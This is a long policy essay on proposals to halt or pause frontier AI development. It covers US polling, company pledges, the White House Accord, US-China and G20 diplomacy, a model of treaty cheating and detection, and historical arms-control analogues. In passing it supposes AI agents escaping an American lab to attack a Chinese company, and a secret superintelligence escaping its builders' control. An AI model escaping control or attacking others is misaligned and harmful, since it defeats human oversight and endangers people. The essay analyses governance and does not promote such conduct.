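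Opposition to data centers is easier to measure because people know what a data center is. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 61% of about 1,300 adults surveyed in June and July 2026 opposed "the construction of new data centers in your area," up 12 points since February and March. An Economist/YouGov poll found 60% against a data center in their community and 24% in favor. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) reports that a plurality also wanted construction stopped nationwide.

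The Annenberg survey gives a good reason not to count opponents of local data centers as supporters of an AI halt. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points while Americans' broader views of AI stayed about the same. The Miami Herald lists the usual complaints as energy and water use, electronic waste and noise. A developer could address most of them by building somewhere else, which would not slow AI.

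The table lists these results roughly by breadth, with data centers last because a local ban restricts buildings rather than AI itself.

| Object of the halt | Survey | What counted as support | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute, 1,004 likely voters, February 2026 | Agreeing to prohibit it until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 69% |
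| Superintelligence | Mousicos, 1,000 registered voters, September 2026 | Opposing companies building it | 58% |
| AI smarter than humans | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Agreeing that companies must first show they can control it | 82% |
| Superhuman AI | Bryson Gillette, 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | Wanting it never, or only once it is safe | 64% |
| Expert-level AI | The same survey | Wanting it never, or only once it is safe | 57% |
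| Superintelligence, plus a pause on advanced AI | Common Dreams, over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Backing the Sanders-Casar bill | 68% |
| All AI stronger than today's | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Choosing a ban over no regulation | 63% |
| All AI stronger than today's | The same survey | Choosing a ban over guardrails | 21% |
| New local data centers | Annenberg Public Policy Center, about 1,300 adults, June–July 2026 | Opposing construction | 61% |

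Support does not fall steadily as the proposals in the table widen, so breadth alone does not determine it. The first four rows cover nearly the same technology, yet support for them ranges from 58% to 82%. The bill covers far more and has more support than two of them.

The table does not include a compute cap, which would be hard to explain to a voter in one sentence. In a 2023 national survey, 64% of Americans supported the closest equivalent, a global ban on data centers large enough to train smarter-than-human AI. In the same survey, 63% supported banning smarter-than-human AI itself, and 69% supported a six-month pause on AI development. The pause would probably have been the broadest of the three while it lasted, and it was also the most popular. People may have found six months easier to accept than a ban with no end date.

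### Conditions, agreement and unfamiliar words

Making a halt last only "until" a condition is met probably raises support a lot. On roughly the same technology, 82% agreed with a halt that would last until companies could show control, while 58% opposed building it when the question had no such condition. The samples and dates differ, so the condition may not account for all 24 points. But a condition allows people who disagree to give the same answer. Someone who thinks companies will prove their systems safe next year can support this halt, and so can someone who thinks they never will. These two people would disagree once a government had to decide whether the proof was good enough.

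Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster says. In the 2023 survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI down. When the question was about opposing such regulation, 37% said they opposed it, but consistent answers would have put that figure at 29% or less. In the institute's 2025 survey, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% must have supported both, even though a company cannot pause development and continue it slowly at the same time.

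People who work in AI were no more consistent. In Bryson Gillette's results, 52% of them supported unrestricted development, yet the approach they supported most was heavy regulation. Forced choices, like those in the AI Policy Institute survey, keep respondents from supporting conflicting policies, which is one reason to take the 21% more seriously than the 82%.

Unfamiliar terms seem to have the opposite effect, because people who do not know a term often say they are unsure. In the February 2026 survey, 24% were unsure about prohibiting superintelligence, compared with 14% for a rule that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. Very few people opposed either. A narrow ban may therefore lose some support because it concerns something most people have never seen. A campaign could persuade unsure people to support the ban or scare them into opposing it.

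The order and labeling of questions can also affect answers. The voters in that survey saw the superintelligence item under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge," after choosing between several pairs of statements about human control and regulation. The Future of Life Institute also launched the Statement on Superintelligence, so it had an interest in the result. A neutral pollster might well have found a number lower than 69%, though none of this makes that figure false.

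Pollsters who aren't promoting a campaign have mostly asked how people feel about how fast AI is advancing. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought it was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% wanted it faster (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% thought so, 27% were content with the pace and 8% wanted it faster (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

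These results agree closely, so the unease is real and does not depend on who pays for the poll. But a person who thinks AI is moving too fast might be satisfied with safety tests and oppose all four halts. The surveys are also all American, and a treaty would need support in other countries, where people may have quite different views of AI and of the United States.

### China and the cost of stopping

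Most of these questions asked people to accept a benefit without mentioning its drawbacks. The best way to measure how China's participation affects support would be to tell half of the voters surveyed that China had joined the halt and the other half that it had not, but the existing evidence is less direct.

When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards, 55% supported them and 26% opposed them. Republicans were less supportive, with 49% for and 33% against. The question gave arguments on both sides, including the objections that adversaries such as China would carry on "developing AI without restrictions" and that foreign governments would gain influence over American companies. Compulsory domestic safety testing, in a question that also gave both sides' arguments, had 71% support and 13% opposition. Each of the two objections to international standards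 may account for some of the difference.

Voters do not seem eager to race China on AI. In an earlier poll that TIME published, a large majority doubted the argument that the United States should race ahead without domestic rules to compete with China. In the October AP-NORC poll, fewer than half thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China, while about eight in ten thought it highly important to keep AI under human control.

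But they do not want to fall behind either. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage over giving developers freedom to innovate, while 17% chose developers' freedom. A halt that bound only American companies would limit that freedom, which few people put first, but it could also reduce the American lead. Castro made this objection to the Sanders-Casar bill.

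Support for a ban can survive opposing arguments that most people find convincing. A University of Maryland survey gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can kill without a human decision. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that enemies might use such weapons anyway. More people found the supporting arguments convincing, and after hearing both sides, 74% supported the treaty, with an international agency to enforce it. This is encouraging for a superintelligence ban, which would also forbid something that ordinary people do not use.

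A ban that affected people's work would probably be less popular. The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls, found that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. A ban on automation differs from all four halts, which would let businesses keep using existing AI. But the poll suggests that voters' tolerance for a restriction depends more on whether it affects them than on how much research it stops.

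### Whether the issue moves votes

Legislators can easily ignore support that does not affect anyone's vote. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. Half of them thought AI was moving too fast. The poll was sponsored by a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a leading target of the AI industry during his failed campaign for Congress. Bores had strong reason to want AI to rank higher, so the low ranking is more believable than a result that suited him would be.

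In another survey, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, but Gizmodo reports that it had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue and had overtaken abortion, guns and climate change. The two rankings may not differ much, since a list of 13 issues may leave out many of those that AI had overtaken. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, though people are not especially good at predicting what they will care about later.

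People's top concerns are mostly about money and safety in the near future. Nearly four in five people in the survey that Gizmodo covered worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. In a July survey of 1,000 registered voters by the think tank Third Way and the polling firm GBAO, voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families (Whittaker, 2026, *Proceed with Caution*). A superintelligence ban, the narrowest halt, would not address jobs lost to today's AI or electricity bills, so it may be the hardest halt to get anyone to vote for, even if it is the easiest to agree with in a poll.

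A politician who wanted to slow AI might find more active support for a ban on building data centers than for a ban on superintelligence, though many people would vote for the data center ban because of concerns about noise and water. On June 2, 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers, which the Miami Herald believes is the first that any American city has adopted by ballot initiative. New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centers, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, although campaigners have found statewide bans harder to win. By October, data centers had also become a prominent issue in major midterm races, the Associated Press reported.

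Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few Americans thought either party would handle it better. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, so a candidate would probably find it easier to run on a halt in a Democratic primary than in a general election.

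Contributors to The Argument think voters will treat the danger as theoretical until they see it in their own lives, and worry that only a crisis would change this. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the closest thing to such a crisis so far. In a Pew poll five months before the attack, 63% of people thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in an AP-NORC poll three months after it.

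## Which halts would governments and AI companies accept?

The United States, China and a few companies could stop most frontier development if they agreed to, and a halt of any breadth would achieve little without them. Several of the companies say they would slow down if their rivals did. Both governments say people must stay in control of AI, but neither has agreed to halt any AI development.

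### What the companies have offered

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier AI development. It said it expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Quartz reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who helped write the statement, told CNN that the industry was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

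Anthropic's demanding conditions for a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop on the same terms, each with a way to check on the others. The laboratories would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic argued that one company pausing alone would achieve much less, because it would mainly change which company led.

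A pause on these terms would be about as broad as a frontier halt while it lasted. But the offer requires little of Anthropic until somebody builds a way to check compliance, which the company has promised to work on. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and Amodei have also said they would slow down if others did. No company will stop if each waits for the others. A law could solve that problem among American companies, but not between American and Chinese ones. Amodei has since called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, which makes Anthropic's June offer look less firm.

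His September plan for pacing AI was narrower and easier for rivals to welcome. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Three months earlier, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Musk would never agree to one. Musk's favorable response doesn't commit him to anything, so Giansiracusa may still be right.

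Some employees would go further than the companies they work for, including those at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. They cannot adopt a ban themselves, but if a government adopted one, people like them would be its most useful informants.

### Why companies prefer capability limits

A frontier halt would take away what investors are paying for, because valuations like Anthropic's make sense only if much better models are coming. Quartz reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and that by September its leaked IPO prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

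A halt would also divide the companies. Forbidding them to surpass today's best model would make the leader wait while its rivals caught up, whereas banning all large training runs would prevent the rivals from ever catching up. A limit that rises as safeguards improve would avoid both outcomes and let every company tell its investors that growth will continue. A company with a large safety team might also expect to pass each safety test before its competitors.

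Karpf turns this last point into a charge of self-interest. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way. He notes that Anthropic was already winning the race and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

Karpf objects more specifically to the outside evaluators who would work inside each company. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply for those jobs, and that evaluators paid equally well by Anthropic's own funders would hardly be independent. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because governments require it. He thinks a better comparison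 is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take, according to *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* in Outlook Business. David Sacks accused Anthropic of asking the government to save people from Anthropic itself.

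saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects a similar charge against an earlier Amodei essay, seeing in it a real sense of obligation to describe what is coming. But a reader's impression of his character cannot settle the matter. A better reply is that in November Amodei proposed a law containing embedded evaluators and a speed limit. Anthropic could not withdraw from a law as it withdrew its own promise to pause, so the proposal partly answers Karpf's complaint about enforcement.

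A rule can suit a company and still make AI safer. But the critics do show that a company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is good, and that these companies are unlikely to volunteer for a frontier halt.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Basu reports that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding." It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

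The Accord does not limit what anyone may build, so a company could pass every audit and train a model ten times larger the next day. Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start," while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

On December 3, the White House said the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The Accord also mentions possible future laws, and the White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Making the Accord binding would address some of Karpf's worries about voluntary audits, but it would create a safety law rather than a halt.

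Trump has repeatedly opposed anything stronger. He rejected any international scheme to govern AI in his September speech to the United Nations. Later that week he said of regulation that he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). His stated reason is to preserve American leadership. All four halts would give up some of that leadership, though a superintelligence ban would be the last to do so.

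### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that before the first summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents, and that the negotiators kept American limits on chip exports out of the talks.

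The leaders agreed in Washington in late September to set up the channel and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese company, a quick warning through the channel might persuade Beijing that the American government had not ordered the attack. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

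ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without trying to define it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

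None of these agreements stops either country from building a stronger model. The word "superintelligence" doesn't imply such a limit either, because the White House said Xi had accepted Trump's use of "super intelligence" for all AI (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

In public, Xi has sounded more willing than Trump to accept limits. In Washington he called for AI to remain under human control, and in Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to work together on safety while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government can endorse human control without limiting what it builds, so Xi's call for it does not show that China would accept a halt. A country that is behind in AI also has an interest in slowing the leader.

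Trump accepted guardrails with China on the same day he rejected global rules. A deal between the United States and China, the first step in MIRI's plan, may therefore be easier to reach than the worldwide treaty PauseAI wants.

### The United Nations and Britain's G20 plan

Many other governments want stronger controls. In September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly for "responsible pacing," and the presidents of France and Finland also pressed for tougher rules. Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that countries should cooperate, share standards for testing models and disclose incidents better. Neither Finland nor Norway has a leading frontier developer, so signing the declaration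 required little of them and does not bind the companies that a halt would most need to cover.

Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted every country to halt development of the most dangerous abilities, especially recursive self-improvement, and to ban companies that ignored basic safety rules from its market. Smaller countries could impose such bans without American or Chinese consent. A banned company would lose income but could keep training models for its remaining customers.

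Britain has the most developed diplomatic plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a compact during Britain's 2027 presidency. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)).

On November 30, Burnham quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. These concerns could be an argument for stopping, but Burnham's compact would not stop anyone. The compact might also come late. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)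 reports that the leaders' summit is in November 2027, and that Burnham said the world could not wait that long.

The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That leaves little room for Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. Lawmakers campaigning in Britain and Canada can build support, but they need a government to act on it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Burnham, in turn, needs the cooperation of the United States and China.

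### The two-state problem

Suppose the United States and China sign a halt, and one of them considers building a superintelligence in secret. If *d* is the chance that the other country catches the violation in time to stop it, cheating pays when:

*(1 − d) × gain from success > d × cost of being caught*

If a country would gain nine times as much from cheating successfully as it would lose by being caught, cheating is unprofitable only when the chance of detection, *d*, is at least 90%. That chance rises with the length of the violation. If inspectors have the same chance *q* of noticing it each month, then over *m* months *d* = 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵐ*.

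A broader halt stops both countries while they are further from superintelligence, so a country that cheats has more work left and inspectors have more months to notice. The months in this table are invented, and the last column is derived from them. The capability pause sets its threshold at today's best models, and the frontier halt includes MIRI's low training limit and its restrictions on research.

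| Halt | Likely effect on the American lead | Months a cheater needs | Monthly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Lasts until American companies reach the line, then shrinks | 3 | 54% |
| Compute cap | Shrinks, because much of the lead comes from having more chips | 6 | 32% |
| Capability pause | Shrinks as Chinese companies catch up to the threshold | 12 | 17% |
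| Frontier halt | Mostly frozen | 24 | 9% |

The three-month figure for the superintelligence ban applies once companies are close to the ban's limit. When governments sign the ban, a cheater might need years to reach that limit, so the ban would seem safe at first but become more dangerous to rely on as companies get closer. To have a 54% chance of noticing a violation each month, inspectors would probably have to work permanently inside every leading laboratory.

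Inspectors are more likely to notice a breach of a compute cap if the breach requires an unusually large cluster, though some frontier models no longer need one. The 9% figure for the frontier halt may be too optimistic, because a cheater could spend the first 18 months on small experiments that nobody can see and start large training runs only in the last six. Inspectors would then need the same 32% as under the compute cap.

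The United States and China would also disagree about which halt was fair. Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says the American lead rests mainly on greater access to computing power. A compute cap could therefore appeal to China because it would remove the main American advantage. A frontier halt would leave China permanently behind, so Beijing would probably ask for something in return. Better chips are the obvious request, but Washington kept export controls out of the September talks and tightened them just before the November summit.

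A country that is ahead can also tolerate slower detection. If the United States led by six months and discovered Chinese cheating after four, it would still be ahead. China would have no such margin, because any American cheating would leave it further behind. It would therefore need better inspections than the United States, and the same treaty might satisfy the United States but not China.

All of this assumes a government would want to win. If its leaders thought a secret superintelligence was as likely to escape their control as to obey them, and that an escape would be as bad as victory would be good, the expected gain would be zero. They would have no reason to cheat even if nobody was watching. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests he sees a much larger gain. Persuading him otherwise might do more for a halt than better inspections would.

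### Goldstein's case that the race cannot slow

In June, Goldstein agreed with Anthropic's warning but thought the company had understated the obstacles to AI arms control. He listed five: time is short, past arms control is a poor model, inspectors would have to cover every developer in the world, they would need control of the chip supply, and China is unlikely to cooperate.

His point about time is strongest against the broadest halts. Anthropic says that earlier systems for verifying treaties took decades to build, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. But a halt could begin with an imperfect system, with officials registering chips and monitoring the largest data centers while they developed better methods.

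Chip supply may make a halt easier to enforce, because so few companies design and make AI chips. This concentration also reduces the number of developers that inspectors need to cover, at least for the largest models. Controlling supply would not help with chips that people have already bought or smuggled.

Goldstein argues that China has shown interest in safeguards largely to weaken the American advantage. That may be true, but wanting to slow the United States would give China a reason to accept a treaty that binds both countries. By November, Trump was the leader openly rejecting global rules. The September and November agreements are small, but the two governments reached them within months of Goldstein's article and during a trade dispute.

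Companies can also slow down for short periods, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026, so Goldstein is too pessimistic if he means that nothing can slow the race. His pessimism is much better supported when applied to a long halt that both countries could verify, since neither has begun to set one up.

### Backers with the power to act

| Actor | Position in late 2026 | Closest halt | Power to adopt it |
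|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary audits, and no global rules | None | Could bind American companies |
| China | Human control and joint work on safety | None | Could bind Chinese companies |
| Britain | A G20 compact on control, reporting and independent checks | None | Could bind work done in Britain |
| Anthropic | A 14-day wait before using new models for capability research, and a pause if others verifiably pause | Capability pause, or a conditional frontier halt | Over its own models |
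| OpenAI | Shared limits that rise with safeguards | Capability pause | Over its own models |
| Sanders, Casar and Sobel | A ban on superintelligence, with a wider pause in the American bill | Superintelligence ban | None without a majority |
| Aguirre | A cap on training and operation | Compute cap | None |
| MIRI and PauseAI | A treaty to stop stronger general AI | Frontier halt | None |

Capability limits are the only kind of halt with backers who can put them into effect. Those backers have adopted very little so far. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a restriction, but far weaker than a capability pause, and OpenAI has not said where its first shared limit would be.

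The superintelligence ban has the longest list of famous supporters, and there are bills for it in two legislatures, but neither government backs it. The compute cap has been designed in detail, but no major company or government supports it. Anthropic supports a frontier halt on a condition that it cannot meet by itself. That support could matter a great deal if the US and Chinese governments ever agreed to stop together.

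## Have narrow bans led to wider ones or replaced them?

If governments will accept only a narrow halt for now, campaigners have to decide whether to take it. It could lead to a broader halt, or it could satisfy enough people that nobody pushes for more. Governments have previously argued about how much to ban when dealing with nuclear tests, human cloning, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and warships. Of the four, only the ban on ozone-damaging chemicals widened quickly and lasted.

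### Nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from one American explosion reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public alarm spread around the world. The three governments stopped testing in late 1958 and began to negotiate a ban on all tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the talks through declassified American documents.

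The hardest question was how to police underground tests. Monitoring stations could detect an explosion in the air, but a small one underground looked much like an earthquake, so American officials wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. They first asked for 20 visits a year, then came down to between 8 and 10, and President Kennedy was willing to consider 5. The Soviets offered two or three. Their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

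A mistake hindered agreement on banning underground nuclear tests. In January 1959, American officials announced that these tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than scientists had thought. Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

In July 1963, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, because it would avoid the problem of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, and the U.S. Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

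Burr and Montford count the Limited Test Ban Treaty as a public health success because it ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty also made underground testing routine, which helped the superpowers develop new weapons, and it eased the fear of fallout that had driven the campaign for a full ban. That campaign revived only as the Cold War was ending.

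After the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, governments made some attempts to restrict nuclear tests further. The Nixon administration negotiated the Threshold Test Ban in 1974, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. In 1988, some countries proposed extending the 1963 treaty to underground tests. The United States strongly opposed any such amendment, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* notes, and each of the three original members had a veto.

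The UN General Assembly adopted a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty in September 1996, 33 years after the narrow one. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have all ratified it. The United States, China and several others never have, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

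Monitors can very probably detect any nuclear test above one kiloton, so detection is no longer much of an obstacle to a full ban on testing. But the U.S. Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, after Republicans argued that other countries could cheat and that the United States might need to modernize its weapons.

Countries have nevertheless mostly behaved as if the treaty were in force. Only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century. Trump ordered new American tests in October 2025, but none had taken place by September 2026. The UN's disarmament chief has warned that any resumption of testing could set off an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

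### Human cloning

Every UN member wanted to ban the cloning of babies, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, but they could not agree about cloning embryos for medical research. Some governments wanted to ban both, while others wanted a treaty that would ban only the cloning of babies and let each country decide about research.

By the autumn of 2003, 45 countries, including the United States and Costa Rica, had sponsored the broad version. Another 14, including Belgium, Britain, China and Japan, had sponsored a rival draft. On November 6, Iran proposed on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference that the UN's legal committee put off the debate for two years. The committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.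 The General Assembly later cut the delay to one year.

Governments then gave up on a treaty and settled for a nonbinding declaration, which the General Assembly adopted on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on countries to ban human cloning insofar as cloning is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that wants to clone embryos for research can deny that its research is incompatible with either. Britain voted against the declaration and said its researchers would carry on as before.

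The Bush administration claimed victory, but the result was only a nonbinding declaration. Supporters of the broad ban held out for it and lost the chance of a binding treaty on the part that everyone accepted. Opponents of the broad ban did not give way either, and some support for it faded during the dispute. Spain, for example, sponsored the broad ban in 2003 but voted against the declaration in 2005.

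### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to reduce, but not end, their use of CFCs. Developed countries would freeze consumption at its 1986 level in 1989, and then cut it by 20% from July 1993 and by 50% from July 1998. Developing countries that used very little could wait another ten years.

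The text of the treaty, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), also contained the means of tightening it:

- **Reviews.** Members had to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from panels of experts.
- **Binding votes.** If members could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could make the cuts on listed chemicals deeper, as long as it represented at least half of total consumption. The decision would bind every member, including those that voted against it, usually after six months.
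- **Automatic cuts.** The 50% cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of members, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.
- **Trade bans.** Members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty within a year. From 1993, developing members that used very little could not export to those countries, and other members had to count such exports as part of their own consumption.

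In 1987, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to halve CFC use by 1998. New measurements soon showed that the damage to the ozone layer was worse than scientists had expected. In 1990, members agreed to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996, according to the EPA's *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. They kept tightening the rules through the 1990s, and the EPA expects the ozone layer to heal fully near the middle of this century.

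Industry could accept this because it had other chemicals to sell. One group of replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed to reduce HFCs too, but not until 2016, 29 years after the original treaty. Even the most successful of the four bans therefore replaced some of the harm with a different harm for a long time.

### Warships

In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships, mainly battleships. They fixed the size of these fleets in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67 and stopped building new capital ships for ten years. Each country could still build as many smaller warships as it liked, as long as they weighed no more than 10,000 tons and their guns were no larger than eight inches.

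Fanning (1995) explains in *Peace and Disarmament* why the limits stopped there. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, so Britain refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it relied on to fight them. The United States could have settled the matter by promising to defend France, but it refused.

Charles Evans Hughes, the U.S. secretary of state, said the Washington Naval Treaty "ends, absolutely ends, the race in competition of naval armaments." In 1923, Japan began building 10,000-ton cruisers and the British naval staff recommended building 17. The U.S. Congress authorized eight in 1924. Cruisers had normally weighed between 6,000 and 7,500 tons before the treaty, but its 10,000-ton maximum became the standard size. The U.S. Navy had wanted cruisers that large before the conference, so the treaty was not the only cause, but the pause in battleship building made them more important.

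A conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers in 1927. Another succeeded in London in 1930, allowing the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Naval Gazing (2019) credits the success to a determination not to repeat the failure at Geneva and to the world economic collapse, which left governments short of money. The agreement also capped the total tonnage of light cruisers, whose guns could be no larger than 6.1 inches. A light cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons, so navies could keep building large ships with smaller guns. The Peace Economy Project says some of the limits were above what the countries already had.

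The wider agreement did not last long. An assassin killed Japanese Prime Minister Hamaguchi, whose government had accepted the London compromise. Japanese delegates walked out of the next conference on January 15, 1936, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the existing limits expired that year.

### Why one ban widened and the others stalled

| Case | Way to widen the ban | Alternative left open | Detection | Pressure after the first deal | Result |
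|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Amendments, with a veto for each original member | Underground tests | Good in the air, poor underground at first | Fell along with the fallout | A full ban after 33 years, still not in force |
| Human cloning | None, because there was no first treaty | Research on cloned embryos | Untested | None to measure | A declaration that binds nobody |
| Ozone | Regular reviews and binding votes | Less harmful chemicals | Members reported production and trade | Rose with the evidence of damage | A phase-out in developed countries after nine years |
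| Warships | A new conference each time | Cruisers | Easy, because ships are large and slow to build | Lasted until the Depression deepened | Cruiser limits after eight years, then collapse |

Alternatives to what is banned can either help the ban widen or defeat its purpose. Companies that replaced CFCs could keep selling refrigerators while doing much less damage to the ozone layer. But navies that built cruisers instead of battleships were still in an arms race, as were governments that moved their nuclear tests underground.

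Detection mattered most at the beginning. Poor detection is the main reason the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. But good detection did not preserve the naval limits, and it has not brought the 1996 treaty into force. Countries may still prefer to compete even when they can see exactly what their rivals are doing.

The ozone treaty's greatest advantage seems to have been its revision procedure, though four cases are too few to prove it. Its members also wanted to use the procedure, because they had good substitutes for the banned chemicals and worsening evidence of harm. The same voting rule would probably not have persuaded the United States to give up underground nuclear tests in 1988, and might instead have led it to leave the test ban treaty.

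### The same conditions for AI

A superintelligence ban is most like the proposed ban on cloning babies. Nobody has built superintelligence, and people who agree on little else can agree to oppose it. They might easily split over precursors such as hacking skills and automated AI research, as governments split over cloning embryos. The comparison is too hopeful in one respect, because no government at the UN was eager to clone babies, whereas several AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and Trump wants to win the race to it.

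The ban could also weaken public pressure before it had reduced much danger, whereas the 1963 treaty at least ended most of the fallout before people lost interest.

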